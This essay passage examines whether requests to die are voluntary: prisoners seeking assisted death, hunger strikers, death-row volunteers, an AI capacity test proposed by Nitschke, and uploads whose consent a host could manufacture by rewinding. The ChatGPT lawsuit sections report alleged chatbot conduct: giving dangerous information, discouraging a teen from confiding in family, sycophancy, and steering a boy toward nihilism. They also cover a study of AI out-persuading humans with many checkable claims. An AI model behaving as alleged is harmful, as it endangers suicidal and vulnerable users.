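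He asked ministers to set up an expert committee and to stop all assisted deaths inside federal penitentiaries until it reported. He thought prisoners should still be able to choose an assisted death, but should make the decision in the community, on parole. The public safety minister promised a policy review by the end of 2021 but did not adopt the moratorium, and pointed out that three of the four deaths so far had taken place outside prison, with outside professionals. But prisoners can remain under the prison's control even in hospital. APTN News' *MAiD in prison* reports that the first three prisoners were shackled while guards, parole officers and officials watched alongside their families.

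The Correctional Service of Canada's *Guidelines 800-9* normally assign the first assessment to the prison's own doctor or nurse practitioner. The prisoner goes on to an outside assessor only if that clinician finds them eligible. Otherwise the process ends, so the prison's clinician can block a request without any outsider examining it. CTV News reports that prisoners, unlike other applicants, cannot choose their assessor or ask for a second opinion. Some prisoners told the researcher Jessica Shaw that they were afraid to raise the subject because staff might label them suicidal and put them in solitary confinement.

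The guidelines also require the prison to pass on security information that bears on a request, such as debts or pressure from other prisoners, which an outside doctor would be unlikely to discover alone. *Medical Assistance in Dying (MAiD) for Canadian Prisoners*, a study of completed cases, describes concerns that such extra steps lengthen the process and keep prisoners from getting the care available outside. Both the requirement and the concerns are reasonable, and the prison could share what it knows within a day or two without deciding the request.

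After an assisted death, the prison service does not have to open an investigation. The prison's head of health services, who helped organise the process, reviews whether staff followed the policy. The European Court of Human Rights criticised a similar lack of independence in *Mortier v. Belgium*. Zinger, whose office normally investigates deaths in custody, complained that the service did not even have to notify him.

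Few Canadian prisoners have asked for an assisted death, but the numbers are growing. Mailhot, a media adviser at the prison service, reported 40 requests and 11 deaths up to March 2024. Wakerell-Cruz reports in *Canadian prisoners opt for government-assisted suicide rather than live behind bars* that a later government answer to Parliament put the totals at 67 requests and 15 deaths. Schadenberg (2026), who campaigns against assisted dying, says in *At least 15 Canadian prisoners have been killed by euthanasia since legalization* that this covers deaths up to September 2025. If the counts are comparable, prisoners made 27 requests in about 18 months, after making 40 in nearly eight years.

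Four Canadian federal prisoners had an assisted death in 2024. That is roughly 0.03 per cent of about 14,000 prisoners, compared with 0.04 per cent of all Canadians. Prisoners are younger on average, so their rate may still be high for their age, but the totals do not suggest that prisons are pushing large numbers of people toward death. The totals also do not show how many people the prisons block. By March 2023, about a third of prisoners' requests had led to an assisted death, whereas 81 per cent of requests in the general population were approved. Prison doctors may be refusing eligible people, or prisoners may be more likely to ask without a qualifying illness.

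The first death of a prisoner on Track 2 was in 2023, according to The Catholic Register. The newer figures do not count Track 2 cases separately, although prison conditions are most likely to matter in those cases. Such cases could become more common if Canada's exclusion for mental illness lapses. Zinger told CTV News that 75 per cent of federal prisoners had a current mental health diagnosis.

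### Hunger strikes

The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Malta on Hunger Strikers* (1991, last revised in 2017) recognises that hunger strikers rarely wish to die, though some are prepared to. Their dispute is often with the prison itself, and when the prison has a striker force-fed, it may both save his life and break his protest.

The World Medical Association's Declaration of Malta forbids doctors to force-feed a competent person who refuses food. A doctor employed by the prison still owes loyalty first to the patient, and must talk to him out of earshot of guards and other prisoners. The doctor should ask him every day whether he wants to continue. The declaration warns that coercion can come from the authorities, other prisoners or relatives. In Northern Ireland in 1981, ten republican prisoners died in a joint hunger strike, and each man who considered stopping knew that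 comrades had already died for the same demands. Some families authorised treatment once their sons or husbands lost consciousness, which may have rescued men from pressure or overridden a free decision.

When a doctor suspects that a striker refused treatment under pressure, the declaration allows the doctor, in rare cases, to revive him and ask again. If he recovers his faculties and still refuses, doctors should let him die without repeated interventions. A striker who meant his refusal therefore endures one unwanted treatment so that a coerced striker can have a second chance. This seems better than what most waiting periods offer, provided that someone moves the striker away from the people who may be pressuring him before asking again.

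Not all courts and governments have accepted the ban on force-feeding. In *Nevmerzhitsky v. Ukraine* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights said that a state may force-feed a prisoner when this is medically necessary to save his life. It found that Ukraine had not shown this necessity and that the way staff fed the prisoner amounted to torture. *The Role of Doctors in Hunger Strikes* (2017) contrasts the court's position with the declaration, which rejects force-feeding even as a last resort. The English High Court ruled in 1995 that prison staff could lawfully respect a competent prisoner's refusal of food. The United States, however, force-fed detainees at Guantánamo Bay.

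Canada moved closer to the declaration in August 2024. Until then, once a hunger striker lost consciousness, federal prison staff disregarded his advance instructions and intervened to keep him alive. The Correctional Service of Canada's *Interim Policy Bulletin 716* (2024) now requires health staff to follow valid instructions.

The best argument for force-feeding a prisoner on hunger strike is that the state took away his freedom and so has a special duty to keep him alive. But a government that can always feed a protester never has to respond to him, and it avoids the embarrassment of his death. Respecting his refusal is also dangerous, because a prison could let him die over a reasonable demand, such as a family visit, that it could easily have met. Someone outside the prison should examine the demand while there is still time to meet it.

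### Condemned prisoners who drop their appeals

A prisoner on an American death row can hasten his execution by abandoning his appeals. Lawyers call such prisoners volunteers. The Death Penalty Information Center, a research organisation, has counted more than 150 executions of volunteers since 1977, about a tenth of all executions in that time. An execution is a punishment, not assisted dying, but courts still have to decide whether the prisoner's choice is his own.

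The Supreme Court set out the usual test in *Rees v. Peyton* (1966), after Melvin Rees tried to withdraw his case. It told a lower court to determine whether he had "capacity to appreciate his position and make a rational choice", or whether a mental disorder might substantially affect that capacity. The lower court found Rees incompetent, and the Supreme Court left his case pending until he died in 1995. A depressed prisoner who reasons clearly can fit both halves of this test. In *Rumbaugh v. Procunier* (1985), a federal appeals court let a severely depressed prisoner give up his appeals because his illness did not stop him from understanding his position or choosing rationally.

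The *Rees* test barely covers voluntariness, although many condemned prisoners spend 22 hours or more a day alone in a cell. In 2000 another federal appeals court ordered a hearing on whether the conditions on Arizona's death row had made Robert Comer's decision involuntary. A judge found that they had not, and Arizona executed him in 2007. Voluntariness is very hard to judge by questioning a man who will return to the same cell whatever he answers. The state could instead move a volunteer to better conditions for several months and then ask him again.

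John Blume, a Cornell law professor who has defended condemned prisoners, studied just over a hundred prisoners who volunteered for execution in *Killing the Willing* (*Michigan Law Review*, 2005). Nearly 88 per cent had struggled with mental illness, substance abuse or both, but these problems are also very common among condemned prisoners who keep appealing. Blume also found that volunteers were disproportionately white men, as are Americans who die by suicide. This is stronger evidence that volunteering resembles suicide, because white men make up less than half of death row.

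Blume proposed that courts should also examine the prisoner's motive. A prisoner who accepted his punishment as just could drop his appeals, but one using the execution to commit suicide could not. Motives are often mixed, and a prisoner could easily learn which answer the court wanted. The proposal also reverses the logic of assisted-dying laws. In Canada a person must be suffering intolerably to qualify, but a condemned prisoner who told a court that he could not bear his life would fail Blume's test. The difference makes sense because the state controls the prisoner's living conditions, seeks his death and can end his suffering by other means.

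A state can also refuse to execute a prisoner who volunteers. Gary Haugen gave up his appeals in Oregon, but in 2011 Governor John Kitzhaber, who opposed executions, granted him a reprieve. Haugen sued to reject it and lost. He had a fair complaint about being left on death row indefinitely, but even a strong right to exit would not oblige the state to carry out an execution. Kitzhaber could have ended the uncertainty by commuting the sentence, as a later governor did in 2022.

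A volunteer may also give up an appeal he would win. James Liebman and colleagues at Columbia University reported in 2000 that courts had found serious errors in 68 per cent of the death sentences they reviewed between 1973 and 1995. Courts could finish reviewing every conviction and sentence even if the prisoner wanted to stop. A sincere volunteer would have to wait longer, but the state would be less likely to execute someone whose sentence was unlawful.

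### A total ban or equal access

A legislature could forbid assisted dying for everyone in custody. This would remove any temptation to save money by letting prisoners die. German courts have so far refused prisoners' requests, according to *Assisted dying requests from people in detention*. By contrast, Canada's justice minister told MPs in a debate published by openparliament.ca that the criteria for assisted dying apply "whether one is in prison or not". Many supporters of equal access start from the principle that prisoners should get the same health care as other people.

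Neither rule works well for all the prisoners described so far, and two more cases show why a ban is too broad. Lilian Thorpe, a psychiatrist in Saskatoon, told CTV News about a prisoner with advanced cancer who had an assisted death in prison. He had been in custody for almost all his adult life and did not want to leave, because the people closest to him were there.

In Spain, Marin Sabau shot and wounded several people in 2021, and police shot him as they tried to arrest him. He was left paraplegic and lost a leg. Victims and prosecutors objected that he should stand trial first, but he received an assisted death in 2022. The victims lost the chance to see him tried, which was an important loss, but making him live in pain until a trial would have used his suffering for their benefit.

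| Prisoner | Under a total ban | Under equal access |
|---|---|---|
| Van den Bleeken | He lives, but nobody has to treat him | He may die before anyone has treated him |
| The Canadian who was refused parole | He dies of his illness in prison | He can have an assisted death but not release |
| Thorpe's patient | He cannot have the death he wanted | He dies among people he knows |
| Sabau | He has to live with his injuries | He dies before his victims get a trial |

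A ban on assisted dying for prisoners would deny it to Thorpe's patient and Sabau, whose suffering came from illness or injury. But giving prisoners the same access and assessment as free people is not enough when the prison controls the alternatives. A free person with the same wish as Van den Bleeken or the man who was refused parole could look for another clinic or go home.

### Release, outside doctors and better conditions

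Release would have helped the Canadian most. Parole boards should consider it as soon as a prisoner receives a terminal diagnosis, whether or not he has asked to die. Considering it only after he asks would give prisoners who want to go home a reason to request death. A prisoner who still wanted an assisted death after his release would be much easier to believe. Prisoners should be free to refuse release, as Thorpe's patient did.

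When a prisoner is too dangerous to release, independent assessors have to come to him. Both assessors should be based outside the prison, and an outside body should appoint them. They should see him without guards in earshot, and if one refuses him, he should be able to get another outside opinion. Prison staff should tell the assessors about threats, debts and his medical history, but should not be able to end the request.

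Outside doctors would not have been enough for Van den Bleeken, because they could not have given him a place in a suitable clinic. He needed a court that could order his treatment by a fixed date. The authorities did find him a place within days of cancelling his euthanasia, although it helped that the Ghent centre had just opened.

If a prison must improve a prisoner's conditions before his request to die can proceed, it can block the request by doing nothing. Letting the request go ahead anyway would mean that he dies because of neglect. A court could reduce this problem by ordering a transfer when the deadline for improvements passes and letting the assessment continue in the new place. It could also fine the prison service for the delay, so that neglect would not cost less than improving conditions. For a prisoner with weeks to live, the assessment and the improvements would have to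 start on the same day.

Canada could also have an outside investigator examine every assisted death of a prisoner, which would cost little because there have been only 15. The investigator should also look at refused requests, because a prisoner who has been refused can still explain what he wanted and what the prison offered him.

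## AI systems that judge a wish to die and AI systems that can encourage one

A prison can shape a prisoner's life and then have its own doctor judge his request to die. Software companies could similarly come to both influence people living at home and judge their requests to die. The Australian campaigner Philip Nitschke wants software to decide who has the mental capacity to choose to end their life, and hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots, some of them about suicide.

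### Nitschke's capacity test

Nitschke, a doctor who founded the right-to-die group Exit International, invented the Sarco, a pod in which a person can end their life without a doctor's help. He believes that any adult of sound mind has a right to die, ill or not, and he complains that psychiatrists who assess the same patient disagree. *The inventor of the 'suicide pod' says AI should decide* (Farrant, 2026) describes his alternative, in which the person would talk to an avatar on a screen and software would judge from the conversation whether they had mental capacity. Anyone who passed would have 24 hours to use the pod before having to take the test again. *Assisted Suicide, on Demand* (proto.life, 2022) describes an earlier plan in which people would have answered questions online and received an access code, with psychiatrists still involved at first.

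Nitschke says early versions of the software work, but nobody independent has validated it. For now he hopes to run it alongside psychiatric reviews. He told Farrant he had not found a psychiatrist who thought it was a good idea.

The software played no part in the pod's first use. In September 2024 a 64-year-old American woman with an immune disease died in the Sarco in a wood near Merishausen, Switzerland. According to Futurism, Nitschke said the AI test "wasn't working" at the time and that a Dutch psychiatrist had assessed her instead. He described the traditional assessment as talking to a psychiatrist for five minutes. If hers was that short, it was much less thorough than Oregon's.

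The Swiss authorities had warned that anyone involved in using the pod would face prosecution, according to Swissinfo's *Journalist data can be used to investigate suspicious Swiss suicide*. Police arrested several people. Prosecutors held the president of The Last Resort, the group that organised the death, for 70 days. They at first suspected him of killing the woman but later dropped that suspicion, as Zrinski reports in *Bundesgericht*. He died in Germany in May 2025.

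The investigation into inciting and assisting suicide went on without him. On 31 March 2026 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court let prosecutors search the devices of a Dutch journalist who had been there. She could not rely on the protection of sources because she was a suspect. On 28 May the court also overturned a decision that had kept prosecutors away from the devices of a lawyer and his junior colleague, whose firm had advised The Last Resort. A lower court must now pick out the relevant documents, according to Swissinfo's *Sarco-Kapsel*. These rulings are about evidence and do not settle whether anyone broke the law. Prosecutors would also have to prove a selfish motive, so a conviction may be hard to get even if they can show who did what.

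### What a valid test would need

Researchers validate a test by comparing its results with a more trustworthy standard. There is no equivalent of a blood test for mental capacity, and the obvious standard is the judgement of psychiatrists, which Nitschke distrusts. *A test for mental capacity to request assisted suicide* (2010) addressed capacity for this particular decision long before he proposed his avatar, but even with agreed criteria, someone has to judge whether a person meets them.

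A reasonable substitute would be a panel of experienced assessors who interview each volunteer separately, read the medical records and talk to people who know the volunteer well. The software would then interview the same volunteers without access to the panel's findings. Many of the volunteers would have to lack capacity, and some would need to have depression, psychosis or early dementia, because software that works on healthy volunteers could fail badly on the people it is meant to assess.

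Overall agreement with the panel would be a poor measure. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people tested lacked capacity. Software that passed all 900 people with capacity and half of those without it would agree with the panel 95 per cent of the time. The developers would need to report separately how often the software passes people who lack capacity and how often it fails people who have it. They would also need a large study. Even if the software failed all 300 of 300 people who lacked capacity, its true error rate for such people could still plausibly be as high as 1 per cent.

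The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Psychiatry and medically assisted dying* (2025) presents the view that strong suicidal intent is itself evidence of how severe a patient's disorder is. A severely depressed man may explain fluently why nothing will ever help him, and software that judges him by his conversation could mistake his fluency for capacity. To find out whether he is right, an assessor has to know which treatments he has tried, and he may report them wrongly. But software that failed everyone with a diagnosis and a strong wish to die would be no better, because it would exclude people who have thought the matter through. The article also presents the view that excluding psychiatric patients discriminates against them.

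Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, told Euronews in 2021 that such systems rely on past data and may entrench existing biases. For instance, a man like Francesc Augé, who struggled to speak after several strokes, could fail because the software misread his slow answers. He would need a person to appeal to and an explanation of why he had failed, but Müller expected that nobody would be able to see how the software reached its decisions.

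The proposal has advantages. Software could interview patients in places like eastern Oregon, where few doctors take part, or the paralysed woman whom no doctor within reach would see. It could ask everyone the same questions and record the whole interview, giving a later reviewer far more information than a doctor's notes. The 24-hour limit would ensure that the judgement was recent, whereas Oregon's assessments can be months old by the time of death. But a permission about to lapse could hurry someone who would otherwise have waited. Human assessors could preserve most of these benefits without letting software decide anything, by watching the recorded interview and then meeting the patient.

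### Coaching

Even a perfect capacity test would not show whether a wish to die is voluntary, because a threatened person can have capacity. If a son has threatened his father and told him what to say, the father may give the same answers as a man who sincerely wants to die, and software that has only those answers cannot distinguish the two men.

Suppose that 5 in every 100 people who take the test are under pressure. If they pass as often as everyone else, 5 in every 100 people who pass are also under pressure, so a pass is no evidence about pressure either way. Rehearsal might even make pressured people more likely to pass. If 95 per cent of them passed and 90 per cent of the others did, the share under pressure among those who passed would rise slightly, to 5.3 per cent.

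Any such test should take place in a supervised room, to keep the son out. But he could have coached his father the week before, and he may be waiting outside to drive him home. Developers could try to detect fear in the father's voice or face, but many people would be nervous in a test that decides whether they may die. A human assessor could still visit the father's home or speak to his nurse, which the software cannot do.

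Nitschke could reply that he objects to these inquiries because they make an adult's death depend on a stranger's permission. This reply has some force for people who resent the questions and are under no pressure from anyone. But it doesn't help the father, and his case is the reason for having an assessor at all.

### Raine v. OpenAI

A chatbot can also move a person toward death. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. That August, his parents sued ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that he confided in the chatbot for months and that it gave him dangerous information and discouraged him from turning to his family.

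Orlins, a New York public defender who is highly critical of OpenAI, cites counts from the complaint in the newsletter *Objection*. ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, and OpenAI's own monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence. If these counts are right, OpenAI's systems detected the danger, but there was no person or rule to ensure a response.

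OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It told the court that he had misused the product and broken its terms, which forbid users to seek advice about self-harm. According to Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company also said that his suicidal thoughts had begun at age 11, that he had told the chatbot that people close to him ignored his cries for help, and that the complaint quotes his conversations selectively. Orlins reports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response disturbing and said that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using the chatbot the way it was programmed to work.

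The terms-of-service argument is a weak moral defence, because a company with hundreds of millions of users can expect some of them to be suicidal teenagers. Adam's history matters more, because it bears on whether he would have died anyway. But it does not clear the company, since someone already at risk can still be pushed further. The full conversations are under seal, so outsiders cannot check either side's account.

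### The other lawsuits

Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in California in November 2025, four of them over suicides. In a motion published with the court's order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that the company built ChatGPT to make people depend on it, with a memory for intimate details, a humanlike manner, constant availability and a strong tendency to agree with the user (sycophancy). The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, warns in *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) that the motion is partisan. It lists five people, aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, whose families brought wrongful-death claims.

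If the lawyers are right about sycophancy, a sycophantic chatbot would be especially dangerous for someone whose wish to die comes and goes. The cancer patients in Chochinov's study changed their ratings of their will to live a great deal within twelve hours. A chatbot is available during the worst of those hours and may agree with the person, while a friend might be asleep or might disagree.

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. His parents say he had no history of mental illness and began asking ChatGPT about Stoic philosophy in January, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). They allege that over three months the chatbot steered him toward nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about life and death. They also say that he asked it directly about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that OpenAI alerted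 nobody. Adults can reasonably want to discuss the philosophy of suicide with a chatbot, and a ban on the subject would be a real loss to them. A company has much less reason to allow these discussions when it knows the user is 15, and the family says OpenAI knew Mathias's age.

No court has yet decided whether ChatGPT contributed to any of these deaths. On 3 February 2026 a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, agreed to coordinate 12 cases, including the Raines', and paused them until a judge was assigned to manage them all. OpenAI had supported coordination, while Adam's father had opposed it. In April a federal judge let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, continue its own suit, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. He ruled only that a related state court case was no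 reason to dismiss it. An earlier suit, over a 14-year-old who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot, ended before a jury heard it, when the company and Google agreed to settle in January 2026.

Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did in June. The eight mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful, and their examples of harm include encouraging suicide or failing to discourage it. This accusation may be easier to prove than a family's claim, because a misleading statement about safety can be unlawful whether or not it led to a particular death.

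The number of lawsuits is weak evidence of whether chatbots have increased suicide overall. The plaintiffs' motion cites 67.7 million weekly ChatGPT users in the United States in August 2025, or about a fifth of the population. About 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year. Even if ChatGPT had no effect on suicide and its users were at average risk, nearly 10,000 of the people who died would be weekly users, and some would have talked to it about dying. Chatbots may also have talked people out of suicide, which wouldn't lead to lawsuits. A particular family can still have a strong case, but it has to rest on the content of the conversations.

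### How persuasive chatbots are

Researchers have measured how well AI systems persuade people on less serious matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. None of the experiments tested persuasion toward death.

In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a position on British policy. They then exchanged text messages for about 14 minutes with either an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The researchers offered the human persuaders incentives, including cash prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the topics and did hours of paid research.

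| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

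The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, replied almost instantly, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false. A dying patient who asks a chatbot about her prognosis and the cost of her care could also have trouble recognizing false claims. Making replies on these subjects shorter and slower would be a simple precaution, although the restricted AI was still about as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

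The study's tasks were very different from deciding whether to die. The participants were paid volunteers talking to a stranger about policy or giving away at most £1, and most people's wish to live is presumably much harder to change than their view of a policy. Someone who is isolated, ill and already wavering might be easier to influence than the average participant, but no experiment could test this ethically. Still, the study makes it unwise to assume that a text conversation is too weak to influence an important decision.

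When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is an argument for waiting periods in assisted dying, since an opinion that fades within months should not lead to an irreversible act. But the follow-up came too late to show how much the effect fades during Oregon's 15-day waiting period or Canada's 90-day one, and a patient could keep talking to the same chatbot throughout the wait. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect, the question that matters most for the lawsuits.

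Studies also disagree about whether knowing about a person makes an AI system more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews one study in which messages tailored to a reader's psychology were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalisation added little. A chatbot that remembers months of what someone has confided in it has far more information about that person than the systems in short experiments.

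### How chatbots answer suicidal users

In a 2025 study in *Psychiatric Services*, Ryan McBain and colleagues at the research organisation RAND asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Thirteen clinicians had already rated how risky a direct answer to each question would be. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the highest-risk questions, but none of the three chatbots reliably distinguished between the middle levels of risk. Gemini often declined even harmless questions, such as requests for statistics. The study thus found that chatbots could be too permissive or too cautious, but it tested only single questions, while the lawsuits are about conversations that went on for months.

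OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. In October it estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, more than a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also reported that an updated model gave the desired response in 91 per cent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 per cent. OpenAI chose the test and graded the responses itself, and because the cases were deliberately hard, the remaining 9 per cent is not a failure rate for ordinary use. Companies have released several generations of models since these tests, so the exact figures are out of date.

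### Laws and company measures

California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they made. People injured by a violation can sue. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help.

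Referrals are worth having, but the Raine case is a warning about relying on them. If OpenAI's account is right, Adam received more than 100. A company could report to California that it had made many referrals without anyone knowing whether any user had called. It would be more useful for an outside body to review a sample of serious conversations, with names removed, to see what the chatbot wrote after the referral.

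Companies have gone further for children. According to Thubron, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, though a month later it relaxed some restrictions on mental health topics. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can alert a parent if a teenager seems to be in acute distress. Mathias Habib's mother says she never got such an alert. Alerting parents could do harm where the parent is the reason for the distress, but it is probably a good rule for most teenagers.

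The same rule would be bad for adults. Augé had asked that nobody tell his family about his request, and an automatic alert would have gone to his father. The 81-year-old man's alert might have gone to the son who was pressuring him. OpenAI has said it was exploring ways for people to name an emergency contact in advance, which is better because the user chooses who gets the alert.

Strict filters can also leave dying people uninformed. A Californian with terminal cancer who asks how to request an assisted death is asking about a legal procedure, and state law explicitly does not class such a death as suicide. If a chatbot gives her only a crisis line number, she may conclude that she is not allowed to ask. The chatbot could instead explain the law and who can apply, and still ask whether she is safe tonight, without giving any information about methods.

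### One system that advises, assesses and gives access

Nobody has yet combined a chatbot with a test of mental capacity like Nitschke's, but a company could do so fairly easily. For example, a woman with a terminal illness might use one assistant for everything. It could explain her scans, help her write to her daughter, keep her company at night and tell her about assisted dying. Some months later, the same assistant could test her capacity and, if she passed, issue the permission for an assisted death.

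By then she has practised her reasons with the assistant many times, so repeating them clearly in the test shows very little about whether they are her own. If the assistant has been mistaking her depression for calm acceptance, it will probably make the same mistake in the test. Another company's test would be a better check, unless both companies built their products on the same underlying model, because the second test would then not be independent of the first.

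Even a small influence could matter. Suppose that 1,000 seriously ill people use such an assistant and that 60 of them would have asked for an assisted death without it. If the assistant led 2 per cent of the other 940 to ask, there would be about 19 more requests, nearly a quarter of the new total. An assistant that tended to discourage requests could talk 20 of the original 60 out of a settled wish. The 2 per cent is invented, and the real figure cannot be worked out from Hackenburg's results. In both cases, though, the people involved could have full capacity, so a capacity test would not reveal the assistant's influence.

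A company whose AI assistant judged people's wishes to die would have its own interest in the results. After the lawsuits over ChatGPT, the safest course for many companies would be to fail everyone, which would block people with a settled wish to die. An insurer that ran the assistant and paid for a person's care would save money if that person passed.

The best argument for a combined system is that the assistant may have more information about her than anyone else. If her son has threatened her, she may have told only the assistant, and a doctor who meets her twice might never find out. But assessors can use this information without giving the assistant any power over the decision. She could let them read the conversations. They could also ask her in private, with the assistant switched off, what it had said about dying and whether anyone had been using it with her.

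The assistant's maker should therefore have no part in assessing the patient or controlling access, and whoever pays for her care should have no part in providing the assistant, assessing her or controlling access. Testers posing as patients could measure how far the assistant's answers lean toward death or away from it. Once independent human assessors had approved her request, whoever controlled access would have to grant it, so that a nervous company could not quietly add its own veto.

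These arrangements depend on her being able to leave the assistant and talk to someone it does not control. An upload might have nobody else to talk to, and its host could restore it to an earlier saved state and try a different argument.

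## How a controller could manufacture an upload's consent or override its wish to stop

Nobody has made an upload, so writers on the subject reason from how people already save, copy, change and rerun ordinary software. A host that could do these things to a person could produce a sincere request to die, or make sure that a sincere request never took effect. For example, if one argument for dying failed, the host could return the upload to a state saved before the conversation and try another, and the upload would not remember the first. A chatbot that gives a dying woman a bad argument for ending her life cannot make her forget it, and she may repeat it to her nurse.

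### Rewinding until she agrees

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes an attack called rewinding in *Secure homes for digital people*. The attacker saves a snapshot of someone's mind and exposes it to "a billion different inputs" until one gets the desired response. Being careful does not help the person much, because the attacker only has to find one situation in which she lets her guard down.

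Suppose a host wants an upload to agree to her own deletion because she costs more to run than she earns. She wants to live, and the chance p that she says yes in any one conversation is only 0.1 per cent. The chance that she refuses in all of n independent runs is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one yes is 1 − (1 − p)^n. This reaches 50 per cent after about 700 runs and 99.3 per cent after 5,000.

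The host keeps the run in which the upload agreed to die and deletes the others. She remembers only one conversation, which ended with her deciding to die. She has decision-making capacity, and she can truthfully tell an assessor that nobody threatened her and that she has never refused.

A yes from her would normally be good evidence of a settled wish to die. Someone with such a wish, who would say yes in 95 conversations out of 100, is 950 times as likely to say yes when asked once as this woman, who would say yes in one out of 1,000. But after 5,000 hidden runs, the host is almost certain to have a yes on file from either of them, so the assessor can learn almost nothing from it. The assessor therefore needs to know how many times the host asked.

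The attempts need not take long. One computer running the upload at normal speed would need about 208 days to hold 5,000 hour-long conversations, but 5,000 computers could finish them in an hour. Storage would be a minor expense. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that storing a human brain at one byte per connection between neurons would take about 100 terabytes, which would fit on a handful of today's hard drives.

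The 99.3 per cent figure depends on the runs being independent, and real ones might not be. Ordinary software gives the same output from the same starting state and input, so the host would have to vary something each time, such as its wording or the news it showed her. More runs would not help if she would refuse whatever it tried, so if there were an even chance that she was that firm, the host would have only about a 50 per cent chance of succeeding in 5,000 runs. But a host that learned from each refusal might need far fewer runs. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, point out that someone with exact copies of a mind could experiment on them to find its psychological weaknesses, perfect an attack, and then use it on every other copy.

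Rewinding can also block an exit. If the upload asked to die and the host profited from her work, the host could replay the conversation until she withdrew the request, and the same formula would apply. This would be like repeatedly reviving a hunger striker who still refuses, which doctors who follow the Declaration of Malta do not do.

### Asking three times

Oregon requires patients seeking an assisted death to make two oral requests and a written one, and a legislator might require three requests from uploads as well. This would do little if the host could save the upload's state between requests. If she has a 0.1 per cent chance of agreeing on each run, the host needs 1,000 runs on average to get the first request. It can then save her state and rerun her from that point until she makes the second, without having to obtain the first again.

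| Requests required | Expected runs if the host can save after each yes | Expected runs if any refusal restarts the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 | about 1 million |
| 3 | 3,000 | about 1 billion |

Suppose an upload has probability p of agreeing to a request in any one run, and the host wants it to agree to k requests in a row. The host needs an average of k/p runs if it can save the upload's state after each agreement, but roughly 1/p^k if each refusal sends it back to the start. If p is 1 in 1,000 and each run takes an hour, getting agreement to three requests would take 125 days of computing with saving and about 114,000 years without it.

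The figure of a billion is also somewhat misleading, because it assumes that her first yes has no effect on the later ones. She would remember agreeing, and people like to be consistent. If her chance of saying yes rose to 50 per cent for the second and third requests, the host would need about 4,000 runs, even if it restarted after every refusal. Repeated requests are therefore weak protection unless an outsider can limit or count the runs.

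An honest assessor with access to the saved state could use the same technique openly, asking her the question in 100 different ways and reporting every answer. That would reveal far more than a single interview. But it would create 100 people, each of whom had a slightly different conversation about dying, and somebody would have to decide what happened to them afterwards.

### Editing the mind and copying the willing

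A host that understood an upload's code well enough might be able to change her wishes without persuading her. Bostrom and Shulman expect that people will be able to reprogram a digital mind's goals and reward systems directly. A host could weaken her attachment to her friends or make each day seem a little more pointless, and she would then ask to die for reasons that felt like her own. It could also remove a wish to die that she had held for years.

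Her approval afterwards would be poor evidence that the change was good for her. Bostrom and Shulman note that someone who has acquired new motives may no longer want to go back. They do not reject all editing, since it could also help people break an addiction or cope with hardship. If an upload asked for an edit to lift her depression and then no longer wanted to die, the edit would be much like successful psychiatric treatment. If the host made the same edit without asking, it would be overriding her decision. An assessor who looked only at the edited mind could not tell the two cases apart.

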